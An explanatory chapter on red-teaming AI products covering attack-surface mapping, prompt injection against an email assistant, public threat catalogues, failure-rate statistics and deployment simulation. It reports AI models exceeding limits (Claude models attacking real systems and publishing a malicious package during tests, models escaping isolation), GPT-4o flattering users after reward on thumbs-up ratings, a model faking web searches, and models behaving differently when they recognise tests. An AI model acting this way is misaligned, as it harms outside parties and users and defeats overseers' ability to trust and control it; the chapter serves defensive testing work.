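By a rough count, the red team's work grows quickly as an assistant gains entry points and actions. If strangers control *m* entry points and the assistant can take *n* actions, the red team has *m* × *n* pairs to consider. An assistant that reads messages and attachments and can only write summaries has two pairs. If it can also send, forward and delete mail, it has eight. The number of action sequences grows faster still. An assistant that takes *k* steps in a row has *n*^*k* possible sequences, or 1,024 for four actions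 and five steps. Most of these would be harmless or pointless, but someone has to identify the ones that are not.

The developer can reduce the attack surface further by having the assistant prepare drafts that the user sends by hand. This is less convenient but puts a person between the stranger's email and the outgoing message. That person becomes part of the attack surface, and Sotiropoulos and colleagues warn that confident, polished explanations have misled people into approving harmful actions. A firmer restriction would let the assistant reply only to people the user has already written to. This would stop it from emailing strangers, but would not help if the attacker had taken over a friend's account.

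### What a test of the model alone would miss

The map's last row is a theft that doesn't involve the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe another such leak, which Weiss and colleagues discovered. Someone who observed the encrypted replies of GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot could reconstruct them accurately and infer what users had been discussing privately.

Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Encryption hid the text of each token but not its length. One length reveals very little, because thousands of words have six letters. A long sequence of lengths rules out most sentences, particularly when the text comes from a chatbot with a fairly predictable style. Security researchers call this a side channel, which is a leak from how a system operates rather than from the contents it is supposed to protect.

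A red team could not have found this leak by prompting the model, because it happened after the answer had left the model. More safety training would not have helped either. According to Microsoft's account, only a more secure way of transmitting the data could reduce the problem. The eavesdropper never had to send a prompt, so a threat model that included only the product's users would have left this attacker out.

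Stolen credentials can have a similar result. Van Tuyl gives the example of Drift, a chatbot product from Salesloft. Attackers broke into one environment, stole the chatbot's access keys and used them to reach many other systems and sensitive data, without needing any new AI technique.

Testing the model on its own is still worthwhile, since a weakness in a popular model can affect every product built on it, but testers also need to check the results in the product.

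### How the public catalogues divide the surface

MITRE, OWASP and NIST publish catalogues of attacks or risks that a team can use to check its map of the attack surface. The catalogues cover much the same material but organise it on different principles.

MITRE's ATLAS, which Microsoft's team uses to label attacks, follows an attack from one stage to the next. It draws on real attacks and on realistic demonstrations by red teams. In November 2025 it contained 16 tactics and 84 techniques, according to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*. That count is already out of date. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that a research project with 16 companies, which finished a phase in April 2026, contributed more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques as ATLAS expanded its coverage of language models and agents. MITRE now updates the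 catalogue every month, and users can filter it to separate emerging threats from mature ones.

Sorting attacks by stage helps a team find the steps that many of them share. In its investigation of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that acts without continuous human oversight, MITRE (2026) used ATLAS to map the attacks and identify "chokepoint" techniques that attackers relied on. A defender who blocks one of these techniques may stop several attacks at once.

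OWASP's 2026 ranking of security risks for language model applications, published in August, has ten entries. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists them in order: prompt injection, leaks of sensitive information, excessive agency, weaknesses in the supply chain, poisoned data or models, uncontrolled use of computing resources, misinformation, exposure of hidden context, flaws in vectors and embeddings, and careless handling of the model's output. Vectors and embeddings are the numbers a system uses to search its documents by meaning. A separate OWASP list for agents, from December 2025, includes poisoned memory, forged messages between agents, and "rogue agents" that act on their own initiative.

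NIST's taxonomy separates predictive AI, such as a spam filter, from generative AI. It classifies attacks by when in the system's life they happen and by the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. Its index for generative AI has five headings: availability (whether the system works), integrity (whether its output is right), privacy, misuse and the supply chain. Prompt injection appears under the first four because the same method can disable a system, corrupt its answers, reveal its data or get it to help with something forbidden.

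| Catalogue | Sorts by | Where the scammer's email would go |
|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS | Stage of the attack | Prompt injection, as one technique in a sequence |
| OWASP list for language models | Ranked risk | Prompt injection, plus excessive agency if the assistant can send mail |
| OWASP list for agents | Type of risk | Agent goal hijack |
| NIST taxonomy | What the attacker damages | Indirect prompt injection, under integrity or privacy |

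OWASP's list is the only one of the four whose order is meant to show which risks matter most. OWASP (2026) bases the list on contributions from hundreds of specialists and research into thousands of incidents, but the ranking does not match the incident counts. Prompt injection is ranked first, yet Infosecurity Magazine reports that it would not make the top ten on the number of recorded incidents alone. Misinformation is one of the top threats by number of incidents but is ranked seventh. OWASP attributes the low count for prompt injection to security teams fighting it so hard that few successful attacks reach a public database. That may be true, but the count would also be low if specialists overrated the danger. The ranking is therefore better evidence of what defenders worry about than of what attackers do.

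Misinformation is also an odd entry in a list of attack surfaces, because it is a harm that can occur without an attacker. OWASP's lists mix methods of attack with things that can go wrong, which makes them less tidy than NIST's taxonomy but more useful to a team that cares about both. Hamin and colleagues describe their terms as a starting point, not an exhaustive set.

### The surface over time

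A map of the attack surface drawn on the day of release leaves out people who could influence the system before or after release. Majumdar and colleagues divide a system's life into seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. Their questions suit an email assistant quite well.

At inception, the people who decide what to build have the most influence, and a red team can ask them how a criminal might use the finished product. In the design stage, engineers choose which other systems to connect. An attacker might alter the input or intercept the output at each connection, so whether the assistant reads attachments matters much more than how its greeting is worded. Designers also decide how the assistant expresses uncertainty, which affects how much users rely on it.

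At the data stage, someone who may never use the system could plant poisoned examples in a public dataset months before the assistant exists. The data can also compromise privacy, because researchers keep finding new ways to identify people in supposedly anonymous data, and collections that are harmless separately may reveal something private when combined. During development, attackers can target the programmers' tools and third-party libraries. An attacker who compromises one of those tools could affect every product the company builds with it.

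At deployment, the company has to distribute the model and its updates, and a red team can test what happens when an update fails halfway. Real users also behave in ways the developers didn't expect. During maintenance, a system's performance usually declines as the world moves away from its training data, but retraining it may introduce new failures. A red team's findings about one version may therefore not hold after the world changes or the company retrains the model.

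Retiring a system can leave parts of its attack surface behind. Other software may depend on the retired system in ways nobody recorded. If the company shuts down the email assistant but forgets to cancel its access keys, anyone who steals them could still open users' mailboxes.

NIST's taxonomy is also organised by stage, but it covers only attacks. Many of the problems in Majumdar and colleagues' seven stages, such as declining accuracy and overreliance, belong to the harm surface. Using both gives a team a more complete but much longer list of problems.

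### The test environment is part of the map

A system can harm outsiders before anyone deploys it. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. One outside partner had built all the tests. In each, a model was given a fictional scenario and had to retrieve secret information from a target machine. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected.

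In the most serious case, a model published a malicious package in a public software repository during a test, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 records, missed the relevant set for one incident from January 2026, which the company found only later. It then searched roughly 481 million records and found no further cases of similar or worse severity.

An attack surface map of a test environment like this has more dangerous entries than a map of most finished products. As is standard in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks that Anthropic adds to its released models. They had instructions to attack something, but the instructions didn't specify which systems were off limits. A supplier controlled the network settings. Any organisation on the internet could have been a victim, and none had agreed to take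 part.

Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, but it also blames the models. Its first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), covered three of the cases, which the company then regarded as closer to operational failures. By September it had concluded that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. When researchers replayed the most serious case with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model still attacked and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous, so a secure network would have contained this behaviour without correcting it.

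Other tests have gone wrong without the same mistake. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave a Claude model internet access and the model took unauthorised actions online. OpenAI disclosed in July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated environment. So a team needs to examine the connections the testers intended, those they left by accident, and those a capable model might open itself.

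Some of Google's rules for its human testers are similar. Fabian and Rosenblatt write that the team may attack only systems that Google's parent company fully owns and manages, that it uses synthetic accounts, and that it must never touch real customer data. It also keeps a detailed log, which helps defenders tell an exercise from a real attack. People can face consequences for breaking such rules, but a model under test might ignore or misunderstand them, so it also needs network controls that work even if it does.

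### Can the map ever be complete?

Nobody can list everything a person might write to a language model. Even if users chose from only 10,000 words, there would be 10^400 possible 100-word messages. Nearly all would be nonsense, but no simple rule picks out the dangerous ones, and a model may react differently to two messages that mean the same thing to a human reader.

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft cite theoretical and experimental evidence that if a model has any chance of producing a given output, some sufficiently long prompt will elicit it. Training can make that prompt harder to find but can't guarantee that it doesn't exist. New abilities also create new routes of attack, as when a model learns to read an encoding that its predecessor couldn't. On this view, part of the attack surface will always be unknown, and the team says the work of securing AI systems "will never be complete".

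Anthropic's incidents are an example. Its pre-release testing had never included a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and could not be solved within its intended limits. Both conditions are easy to describe in hindsight. Anthropic has since added tests for them and thinks other gaps probably remain.

A useful map of an AI system's attack surface has to list the places where text comes in, the information the system can read and the actions it can take, but not every sentence an attacker might write. For many products those lists are short. Van Tuyl suggests asking what identity the system has, what it can read, what it can do, and what happens when someone abuses that access. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP similarly advises assuming that attackers will eventually get past the model's instructions, and limiting what the model can do and what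 its outputs can reach. A bank does much the same when it stops any one member of its telephone staff from transferring a million pounds alone, because it can't list every lie a caller might tell.

This is a strong argument for the first version of the email assistant. Its developer can assume that every incoming message is hostile, remove all links from summaries, and show that no message can then put a clickable link in front of the user. This guarantee holds however the scammer words the message, as long as the software that removes the links works.

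The argument weakens as a system gains abilities. An agent that can browse the web and write its own programs doesn't have a short list of actions, because a program can do almost anything the computer's permissions allow. Systems also tend to accumulate access, and Van Tuyl says most teams underestimate how much theirs have. In Anthropic's incidents, the list of connections was wrong even though it was short and simple.

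Limits on a system's permissions do little to prevent harms that occur when someone reads its answer. A chatbot with no tools, memory or access to private data can still give dangerous advice to a person in distress. For a simple product, a team can reasonably hope to list every entry point and every action, as long as it checks the list against the running system. But it can't list everything people might write or every way an answer might hurt someone, so it has to choose a sample of those to test.

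## How exposure to real users changes what must be tested

A red team should choose its tests based on who will use the product and what for. In the example from Bullwinkel and colleagues mentioned earlier, the same language model powers a creative writing assistant and a tool that summarises patient records. If the model sometimes invents details, that is useful for writing a short story, but an invented allergy in a patient's summary could keep a doctor from prescribing the right drug. The records tool therefore needs tests for invented details that would be pointless for the writing assistant.

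When planning tests, it helps to split a product's exposure into its reach (how many people use it), its population (who they are), the setting in which they use it, and the stakes (what depends on its answers).

A system's reach is how many people use it and how often. Suppose the writing assistant gives a million answers a day and the records tool gives 2,000, and both get an important detail wrong once in a thousand answers. The writing assistant makes 1,000 mistakes a day and the records tool makes two. A team that ranked products by the number of mistakes would spend its time on the writing assistant's short stories.

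Population means who those users are. A general chatbot's users include children, people in distress and people who write in languages its developers can't read. An answer can be safe for most users and harmful to a few, as with the credit card advice described earlier.

Setting covers the circumstances of use, including whether anyone checks the answers. A doctor at the end of a night shift may not compare the summary with the original records, as they might on a quiet afternoon. Testers who always have both documents in front of them will learn little about what happens when a doctor relies on the summary alone.

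Stakes are how much harm a wrong answer could do and whether anyone could undo it. They depend only partly on how advanced the model is. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that a system does not have to be state of the art to do harm. A small, cheap model that summarises records may therefore deserve more testing than a leading model that writes poems.

Red teams probably find the user population the hardest part to imagine. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who red-team generative AI or do closely related work. They were between 20 and 35 years old, only two were women, and more than half had less than a year's experience. Ren and colleagues found that subtler risks to vulnerable users tended to go unnoticed until after release, and that teams lacked user-centred methods. They largely blamed organisations for resisting change or letting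 the work become routine. The study can't show how common these problems are, because the sample was small and some participants recruited one another. Still, it is easy to believe that a young engineer would struggle to predict how a frightened child would read an answer.

Testers can more easily guess how people will use a narrow product. In July 2026, the research organisation NORC published its *THIA Red-Teaming Summary*, about an assistant for people who care for older adults. Five NORC staff members tested it, including health communication researchers and people without a technical background. Five testers may be enough for an assistant that NORC uses only in research studies, but would be very few for one open to the public.

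### How little a clean test rules out

The number of users matters partly because a small test can miss failures that a large public will meet every day. If a team samples *n* ordinary conversations independently at random, and each has a probability *p* of going wrong, the chance of finding no failures is (1 − *p*)^*n*.

To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, set that chance to 5%:

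(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, known as the rule of three. If the true rate were above 3/*n*, the team would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures, so it can put the rate below 3/*n* with 95% confidence.

The table applies the rule to a product with ten million conversations a day.

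| Clean conversations in the test | Highest failure rate still allowed | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 100 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 |

The last column gives upper limits, not forecasts, since the true number could be zero. But a test of 3,000 conversations with no failures, which most people would consider thorough, can't rule out 10,000 failures a day.

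The upper limit on the failure rate is much higher for a small group of users. If children take part in 1% of conversations, a random sample of 3,000 will contain about 30 of theirs. Even if none of those 30 contains a failure, the failure rate for children could still be roughly 10%, which is high enough for all of the 10,000 daily failures to occur in their conversations. A team that wants to show that the 0.1% limit holds for children needs 3,000 of their conversations, which means seeking them out or sampling about 300,000 conversations at random.

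Errors in judging raise the ceiling too. If the judge notices only half of the failures, the limit doubles to 6/*n*.

The rule doesn't apply to a red team's attacks, because they are not a random sample of what users do, so 3,000 failed attacks don't show that the failure rate is below 0.1%. Testers choose attacks they hope will work and usually build each attempt on the one before, so 3,000 attempts may amount to 40 ideas with small variations. Even if the attacks are harsher than ordinary use, their failure doesn't show that ordinary users are safer still, because the team may not have tested what those users ask. A red team might spend a month asking for help with weapons and never ask whether to quit a job to sell candles, though a model that flatters people does damage when it answers that sort of question.

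If 300 of the 3,000 attacks succeed, it would be the same mistake in the other direction to conclude that one user in ten will see something harmful. A team could get a valid limit by drawing its attacks at random from a defined collection, but the limit would apply only to that collection.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Few developers have the resources to run and judge 30 million conversations before every release. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to use a test to predict how a model would behave in a deployment hundreds of times larger.

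Jones and colleagues estimate how likely each prompt in a small test set is to cause a failure, then look only at the highest probabilities, because much of the danger comes from the few worst prompts. They found that the highest probability rises at a fairly regular pace as more prompts arrive.

Suppose the worst of 100 prompts elicits unsafe behaviour once in 10^8 attempts, and the worst of 1,000 does so once in 10^4. If the exponent keeps halving with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts, the worst of 10,000 will do so once in 100 attempts, and the worst of 100,000 once in ten. A developer who tried 1,000 prompts once each would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong.

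More exactly, let *p* be the level that only one prompt in *n* exceeds, and define a score ψ = −ln(−ln *p*). Jones and colleagues assume that, for large *n*, plotting ψ against ln *n* gives a straight line. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it. According to extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample, the upper tail takes one of three shapes under fairly general conditions. Only one of these, the Gumbel distribution, gives a straight line, so experiments have to justify the assumption.

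In the main experiment, a model wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all meant to elicit instructions for making it. Jones and colleagues used between 100 and 1,000 of these to forecast how bad the worst prompt would be among 10,000 to 90,000 others. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which they could calculate without generating text.

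The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time with 900 test prompts and 90,000 to predict. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold, so some forecasts must have been off by far more. The method underestimated the danger in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of the worst ones. Underestimates are the more worrying errors because they could lead a developer to release a model it should have held back.

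A smaller experiment was closer to real use. The researchers collected at least 100 complete answers to each prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a telltale keyword. The method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether at least one prompt would succeed on more than half of its attempts. Another experiment had no attacker. A model received 100,000 different sets of standing instructions, such as instructions to act as a sales or medical assistant, and answered multiple-choice questions about actions like seeking power. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average, though a model's choice between two given options may be weak evidence of what it would do unprompted.

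Jones and colleagues also show that the total risk can be high even when no single prompt is very dangerous. If a million people each send a prompt with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, there is about a 63% chance that at least one of them gets a harmful answer.

The largest simulated deployment was at most a thousand times the size of the test, and both sets of prompts came from the same source. Real attackers change their prompts when the old ones fail, and ordinary users find new uses for a product. The method can extrapolate from a representative sample to a much larger deployment, but it can't account for important groups of people the sample left out.

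### The update that flattered its users

Some common failures get through testing because no test measures them. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced their negative emotions. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to the company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

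OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal could reward agreement, because people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresh information. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but in an early assessment OpenAI said it believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

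Before release, the update did mostly well on automated tests of mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. The safety tests that could block a release focused on direct harm by malicious users, with some high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's, and those users seemed to like it. The company reserved red teaming for frontier models and risky new product features, and it mentions none in its account of this update.

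OpenAI's in-house experts talk to each new model before release, which the company informally calls "vibe checks", and a few of them said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style and did not name sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and OpenAI was researching related subjects such as emotional reliance, but none of its release tests tracked sycophancy. The company chose to rely on its good quantitative results over the unease of a few testers, and released the model.

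The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked. It partly measured the rate of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had also used as a reward. A model trained to get thumbs-up ratings will tend to do well on a test that counts them, whether or not its advice is good. A bigger test group would not have helped much, because a user who asks whether to stop speaking to her family and is told she is right about everything may well give a thumbs-up.

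OpenAI watched the early signs for two days and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday 28 April it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to let behavioural problems block a release even when the metrics looked good, to add tests for sycophancy, and to offer some versions first to volunteers. The tests had stayed much the same while the users and the stakes changed, and OpenAI conceded that it had paid too little attention to how many people now used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

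All of this comes from the company that made the mistake. In its accounts, the company is unusually frank about the decision to launch, but it doesn't say how often the model gave bad advice or whether anyone was harmed.

### Six weeks of complaints about Claude Code

Internal tests can understate how much a change will bother users. On 4 March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort of its coding agent, Claude Code, from high to medium because people had complained that the program seemed to freeze while it was thinking. Anthropic's internal tests had found "slightly lower intelligence with significantly less latency" on most tasks, but users disliked the result. The blogger ice-ice-bear (2026), who quotes those tests, argues that most people never change the default setting, so a small drop in a test score felt much larger in daily use. Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

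In the meantime, Anthropic had made another change. From 26 March, the agent was supposed to discard its older reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour away. A bug made it do so at every later turn as well, and Claude seemed forgetful and repetitive, in Anthropic's words (quoted in Willison, 2026). These faults, along with one caused by a further change, affected different users at different times. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three Overlapping Product Changes* (2026) reports that symptoms varied wildly depending on when people used the product and which features they relied on. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* states that all three faults were fixed by 20 April.

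These faults affected quality, and nobody has described them as dangerous, but a dangerous fault could get past testing in the same way. A tester who opens a session, runs a task and closes it will never trigger a bug that appears only after an hour of inactivity, but programmers leave sessions idle that long every day. OpenAI's update reached everyone within two days, and the problem was clear by the end of the weekend. Anthropic's three faults overlapped, each affecting a different part of the traffic, and took weeks to diagnose.

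### From live use back to the tests

A staged release gives a new version to a small group first, so the developer can learn from its failures while fewer people encounter them. If a product has ten million conversations a day, giving the new version to 1% of users would produce about 100,000 conversations with it each day. A day without failures would put the failure rate for similar users below 0.003%, provided every conversation was checked for the right problem. OpenAI's A/B test was also a staged release, but it measured the wrong thing.

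Incident reports come from users who notice that something has gone wrong. Programmers reported the problems with Claude Code because they could see that their agent had become forgetful. People are less likely to report flattery, because it may please them, or a missing line in a medical summary, because the patient never sees it. A team that builds new tests only from complaints will keep missing such harms.

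OpenAI has since found a way to test a new model on real conversations before releasing it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, randomly sample recent ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user message, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. Software then searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour and counts the known kinds. The share of bad replies is the forecast for the release. After release, OpenAI takes the same measurements on live traffic and compares them with the forecast.

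OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. According to its summary, forecasts across three releases in the GPT-5 series were typically off by a factor of 1.5. For kinds of forbidden content whose real rate changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's older tests, built from prompts that had caused trouble before, did so in 7.

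Williams and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis that their simulation's forecasts for GPT-5.4 would be more accurate than assuming every rate of misbehaviour would stay the same as in the previous model. The simulation did better on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour but not on average, so the test did not support the hypothesis. Many of the rates had hardly changed, which made the assumption of no change hard to beat. The simulation was worthwhile mainly where behaviour changed a good deal, and developers also most need to know about those cases.

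The largest forecasting error concerned "calculator hacking", a minor deception in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. It appeared with GPT-5.1, and when Williams and colleagues later ran their method on that release, they found it would have caught the problem beforehand. For GPT-5.4, however, they forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the live product, and estimate that with a perfect copy of the product the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

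Real conversations also make it harder for a model to recognise a test, which matters if it behaves better when it thinks someone is grading it. When asked to tell tests from real use, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of the conventional tests in each of six groups.

Agents are harder to simulate, because an unreleased agent with access to live systems could do the damage the test is meant to predict. In an experiment with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, another model simulated the tools' responses. When that model had access to the original code, past tool responses and read-only connections, a judge model mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time, almost the same as guessing.

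OpenAI doesn't expect the simulation to measure failures that happen less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of turning up in a sample of one million, so the company describes the simulation as a complement to red teaming. The simulation also replaces only one reply, so it can't show how a user would have responded to a more flattering model over a week. But it could catch sycophantic replies to ordinary requests for advice, if the software that searches the replies flags flattery as a fault.

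Using people's conversations in this way raises a privacy problem. Someone who told ChatGPT about a miscarriage or a debt may not expect the company to replay those words to an unreleased model months later. OpenAI used only conversations from people who let it use their data to improve its models. It left out temporary chats and business accounts, automatically removed names and other identifying details, and published only totals. These measures protect users, but a story can identify someone even without names, and a user who agrees to share a conversation can't consent for other people mentioned in it.

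The protections also limit testing. People with the most to hide may be the most likely to refuse permission or use a temporary chat. If so, the sample will underrepresent the conversations where bad advice would do the most harm. For technical reasons, OpenAI also excluded every conversation with an attached file, which would leave out many medical records.

Outsiders can't use OpenAI's private data, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose contributors gave explicit consent in return for free access to ChatGPT. With 100,000 of these conversations, the average error was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold with OpenAI's recent data. An independent tester could still use WildChat for a rough comparison of two chatbots, though Williams and colleagues didn't test whether it works as well for other companies'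 models.

### Public exercises and field tests

Bringing in the public is another way to learn about exposure before release. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* describes three exercises that the non-profit Humane Intelligence helped to run in late 2024. The largest was part of ARIA, the NIST programme that combines three kinds of test. Any adult living in the United States could enter, and 457 people enrolled. They attacked applications that planned meals, gave travel advice or discussed television without spoiling the plot.

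These harmless subjects stood in for serious ones. A plot twist represented private or dangerous information, a forbidden ingredient represented failures of personalisation such as harmful bias, and an imaginary landmark represented a confident falsehood. Attackers could also score by causing over-refusal, where an application withheld something it should have shared.

NIST's ARIA programme adds field testing, in which people use an application for its ordinary purpose and then answer questions about it. Participants planned either a meal that suited their own diet or a trip they might take. The questionnaire asked whether they would cook the meal or take the trip, which comes closer to measuring harm than a judge's opinion of the text does. According to NIST, a large number of such sessions can show what people were exposed to, how often it made things better or worse, and for whom.

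*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot. Assessors read 508 of the conversations and could not always tell whether an application had broken its rules. In one set of judgements, they answered yes 185 times, no 445 times and "unable to determine" 111 times. In a smaller set that NIST had calibrated, they found violations in 49 of 267. These figures mix attackers with ordinary users, so they don't give the failure rate for either group.

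NIST published example scores for three of the applications, on a scale where 10 is the worst.

| Application | Fixed prompts | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel adviser | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

The rows aren't comparable because each application had a different task. Within a row, the kind of test made a large difference. The meal planner did worst on the fixed prompts and best with ordinary users, while the television guide did worst with ordinary users, who were not trying to break it. Red teaming alone would have made the guide seem somewhat safer than its users found it.

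The numbers are too uncertain to support a stronger conclusion. The fixed test of the television guide used only three prompts. Several of the field testers' ratings fall exactly on points of the answer scale, as they would if very few people had answered. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the mathematics behind the scores, says that without better ways to measure uncertainty, the method is better suited to describing a system than to comparing systems.

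For the second exercise, the organisers invited the 30 highest scorers from the ARIA event to CAMLIS, a security conference, in October 2024. Working in two teams, they tested office software from four companies and tried out NIST's list of AI risks as a guide. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* puts the number of testers at about 40 and reports that they found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards. The government never published the report. A participant confirms this in a blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), pointing to the date, January 2025, and leaving readers to draw their own conclusions. Without the report, outsiders cannot judge how serious the 139 findings were or whether the companies fixed them.

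The third exercise, with Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, tested for cultural bias in nine countries and languages. Its organisers say it supplied useful data for new benchmarks. An exercise like this can reach users whom a red team in California would struggle to imagine or imitate.

*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* concludes that public red-teaming events produce meaningful results and that most countries could run them, but it gives no figures for what the testers found. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest*, which draws on 26 interviews and observation of three public events, questions the public's role, asking whether the public is "an object being secured, or a resource being used". It proposes involving people before a system is finished, when they can still affect what it does. Volunteers who try to break a chatbot for points are a more varied group than a company's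 engineers, but they still don't represent its ordinary users, such as someone asking what to cook for a child with a nut allergy.

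## How the test plan is drawn up

A test plan sets out which failures a red team will look for, who will look for them, which version of the system they will use and what they will record. Ahmad and colleagues describe how OpenAI makes these decisions for its outside testers. The company chooses testers to suit its questions, decides which version of the model they will see, gives them an interface and instructions, and turns their findings into tests it can repeat. The manual that OWASP published in October 2026 has eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, attack surface mapping, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation.

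OWASP's phases match the stages of an intrusion. During reconnaissance, testers might work out which family of models a product uses from how it refuses requests, according to NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual and described its public draft in July. In the persistence phase, they check whether an attack outlasts the conversation in which it began, for instance by corrupting an agent's memory. OpenAI's steps are more like planning a survey, where the results depend on whom the researchers ask and how. A team could use OpenAI's steps to prepare and OWASP's once the attacks begin.

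The *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety*, from Japan's AI Safety Institute, has teams plan twice, first for the whole exercise and then for the attacks. OWASP's *AI security testing* also leaves the design of attack scenarios until the team has studied the system and identified likely threats. This is sensible because a team that writes its attacks before it understands the product will probably have to rewrite them.

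### Starting from the harm

Ahmad and colleagues want each area of testing to come with a question or hypothesis: "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" For the email assistant, one answer is that a scammer who can send email steals the user's password. The words "or what" include harms without an attacker, such as the hospital appointment missing from the summary.

OpenAI's list of areas to test includes privacy, elections and the use of tools. In medicine and law, testers look for over-confidence and invented citations. In the natural sciences, they consider whether the model makes risky work faster, cheaper or possible with less expertise, so they have to compare what people can do with the model to what they could already do without it.

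Starting from the impact, as Bullwinkel and colleagues advise, also helps a team choose its attacks, because it can work backwards from each harm to what could cause it. Suppose an employer uses a model to rank job applications. The obvious harm is that a good applicant doesn't get an interview. The team might suspect that the model prefers certain names, that a rival applicant has hidden instructions in a CV, or that a recruiter has pasted in last year's job description. A team that started from a list of known jailbreaks might not test for any of these.

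But working backwards only covers harms that somebody has imagined, and probably nobody would have predicted GPT-4o's imitation of its users' voices. OpenAI often gives testers open-ended instructions when it wants to learn about new risks, and may specify the subjects and threat models when it wants a more structured test. Most plans need both, and how to divide the time between them is a matter of judgement.

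A team can shorten its list by leaving out attacks that the model is too weak to understand, such as the encoded requests that Bullwinkel and colleagues would not try on a small model. Including them could also make the results misleading, because a model that can't decode a request may reply with nonsense that a judge counts as a safe answer. The team should record why it dropped each attack, because a developer who later switches to a stronger model will need to put it back.

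OpenAI ranks what remains by where it expects the model to have gained abilities, which subjects have caused policy problems before, and how people are likely to use the system. It also considers whether a good benchmark already exists, since an expert's time is less needed for something a program can measure. OpenAI's staff usually make the first ranking because they have seen the early test results. The outside testers then narrow or broaden it, which is useful only if the schedule leaves time to act on their corrections.

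### Choosing the testers

The subjects at the top of the ranking largely determine who should do the testing. Ahmad and colleagues list profession, education, age, gender, location and language among the things to consider. Expertise matters most when somebody has to judge an answer. A layperson can hardly tell whether a fluent set of instructions for a laboratory experiment would work. Ahmad and colleagues expect this problem to grow, because judging the answers of more capable models will require more knowledge.

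Experts in a subject don't necessarily know how people will use a chatbot. Ren and colleagues interviewed someone who worked on an AI system for psychological therapy. Psychologists had advised the company, but users were often confused or dissatisfied when the AI sent them standard psychological questionnaires, so the company shortened the questionnaires. A test plan for such a product needs people like its future users to question the chatbot and psychologists to judge its answers.

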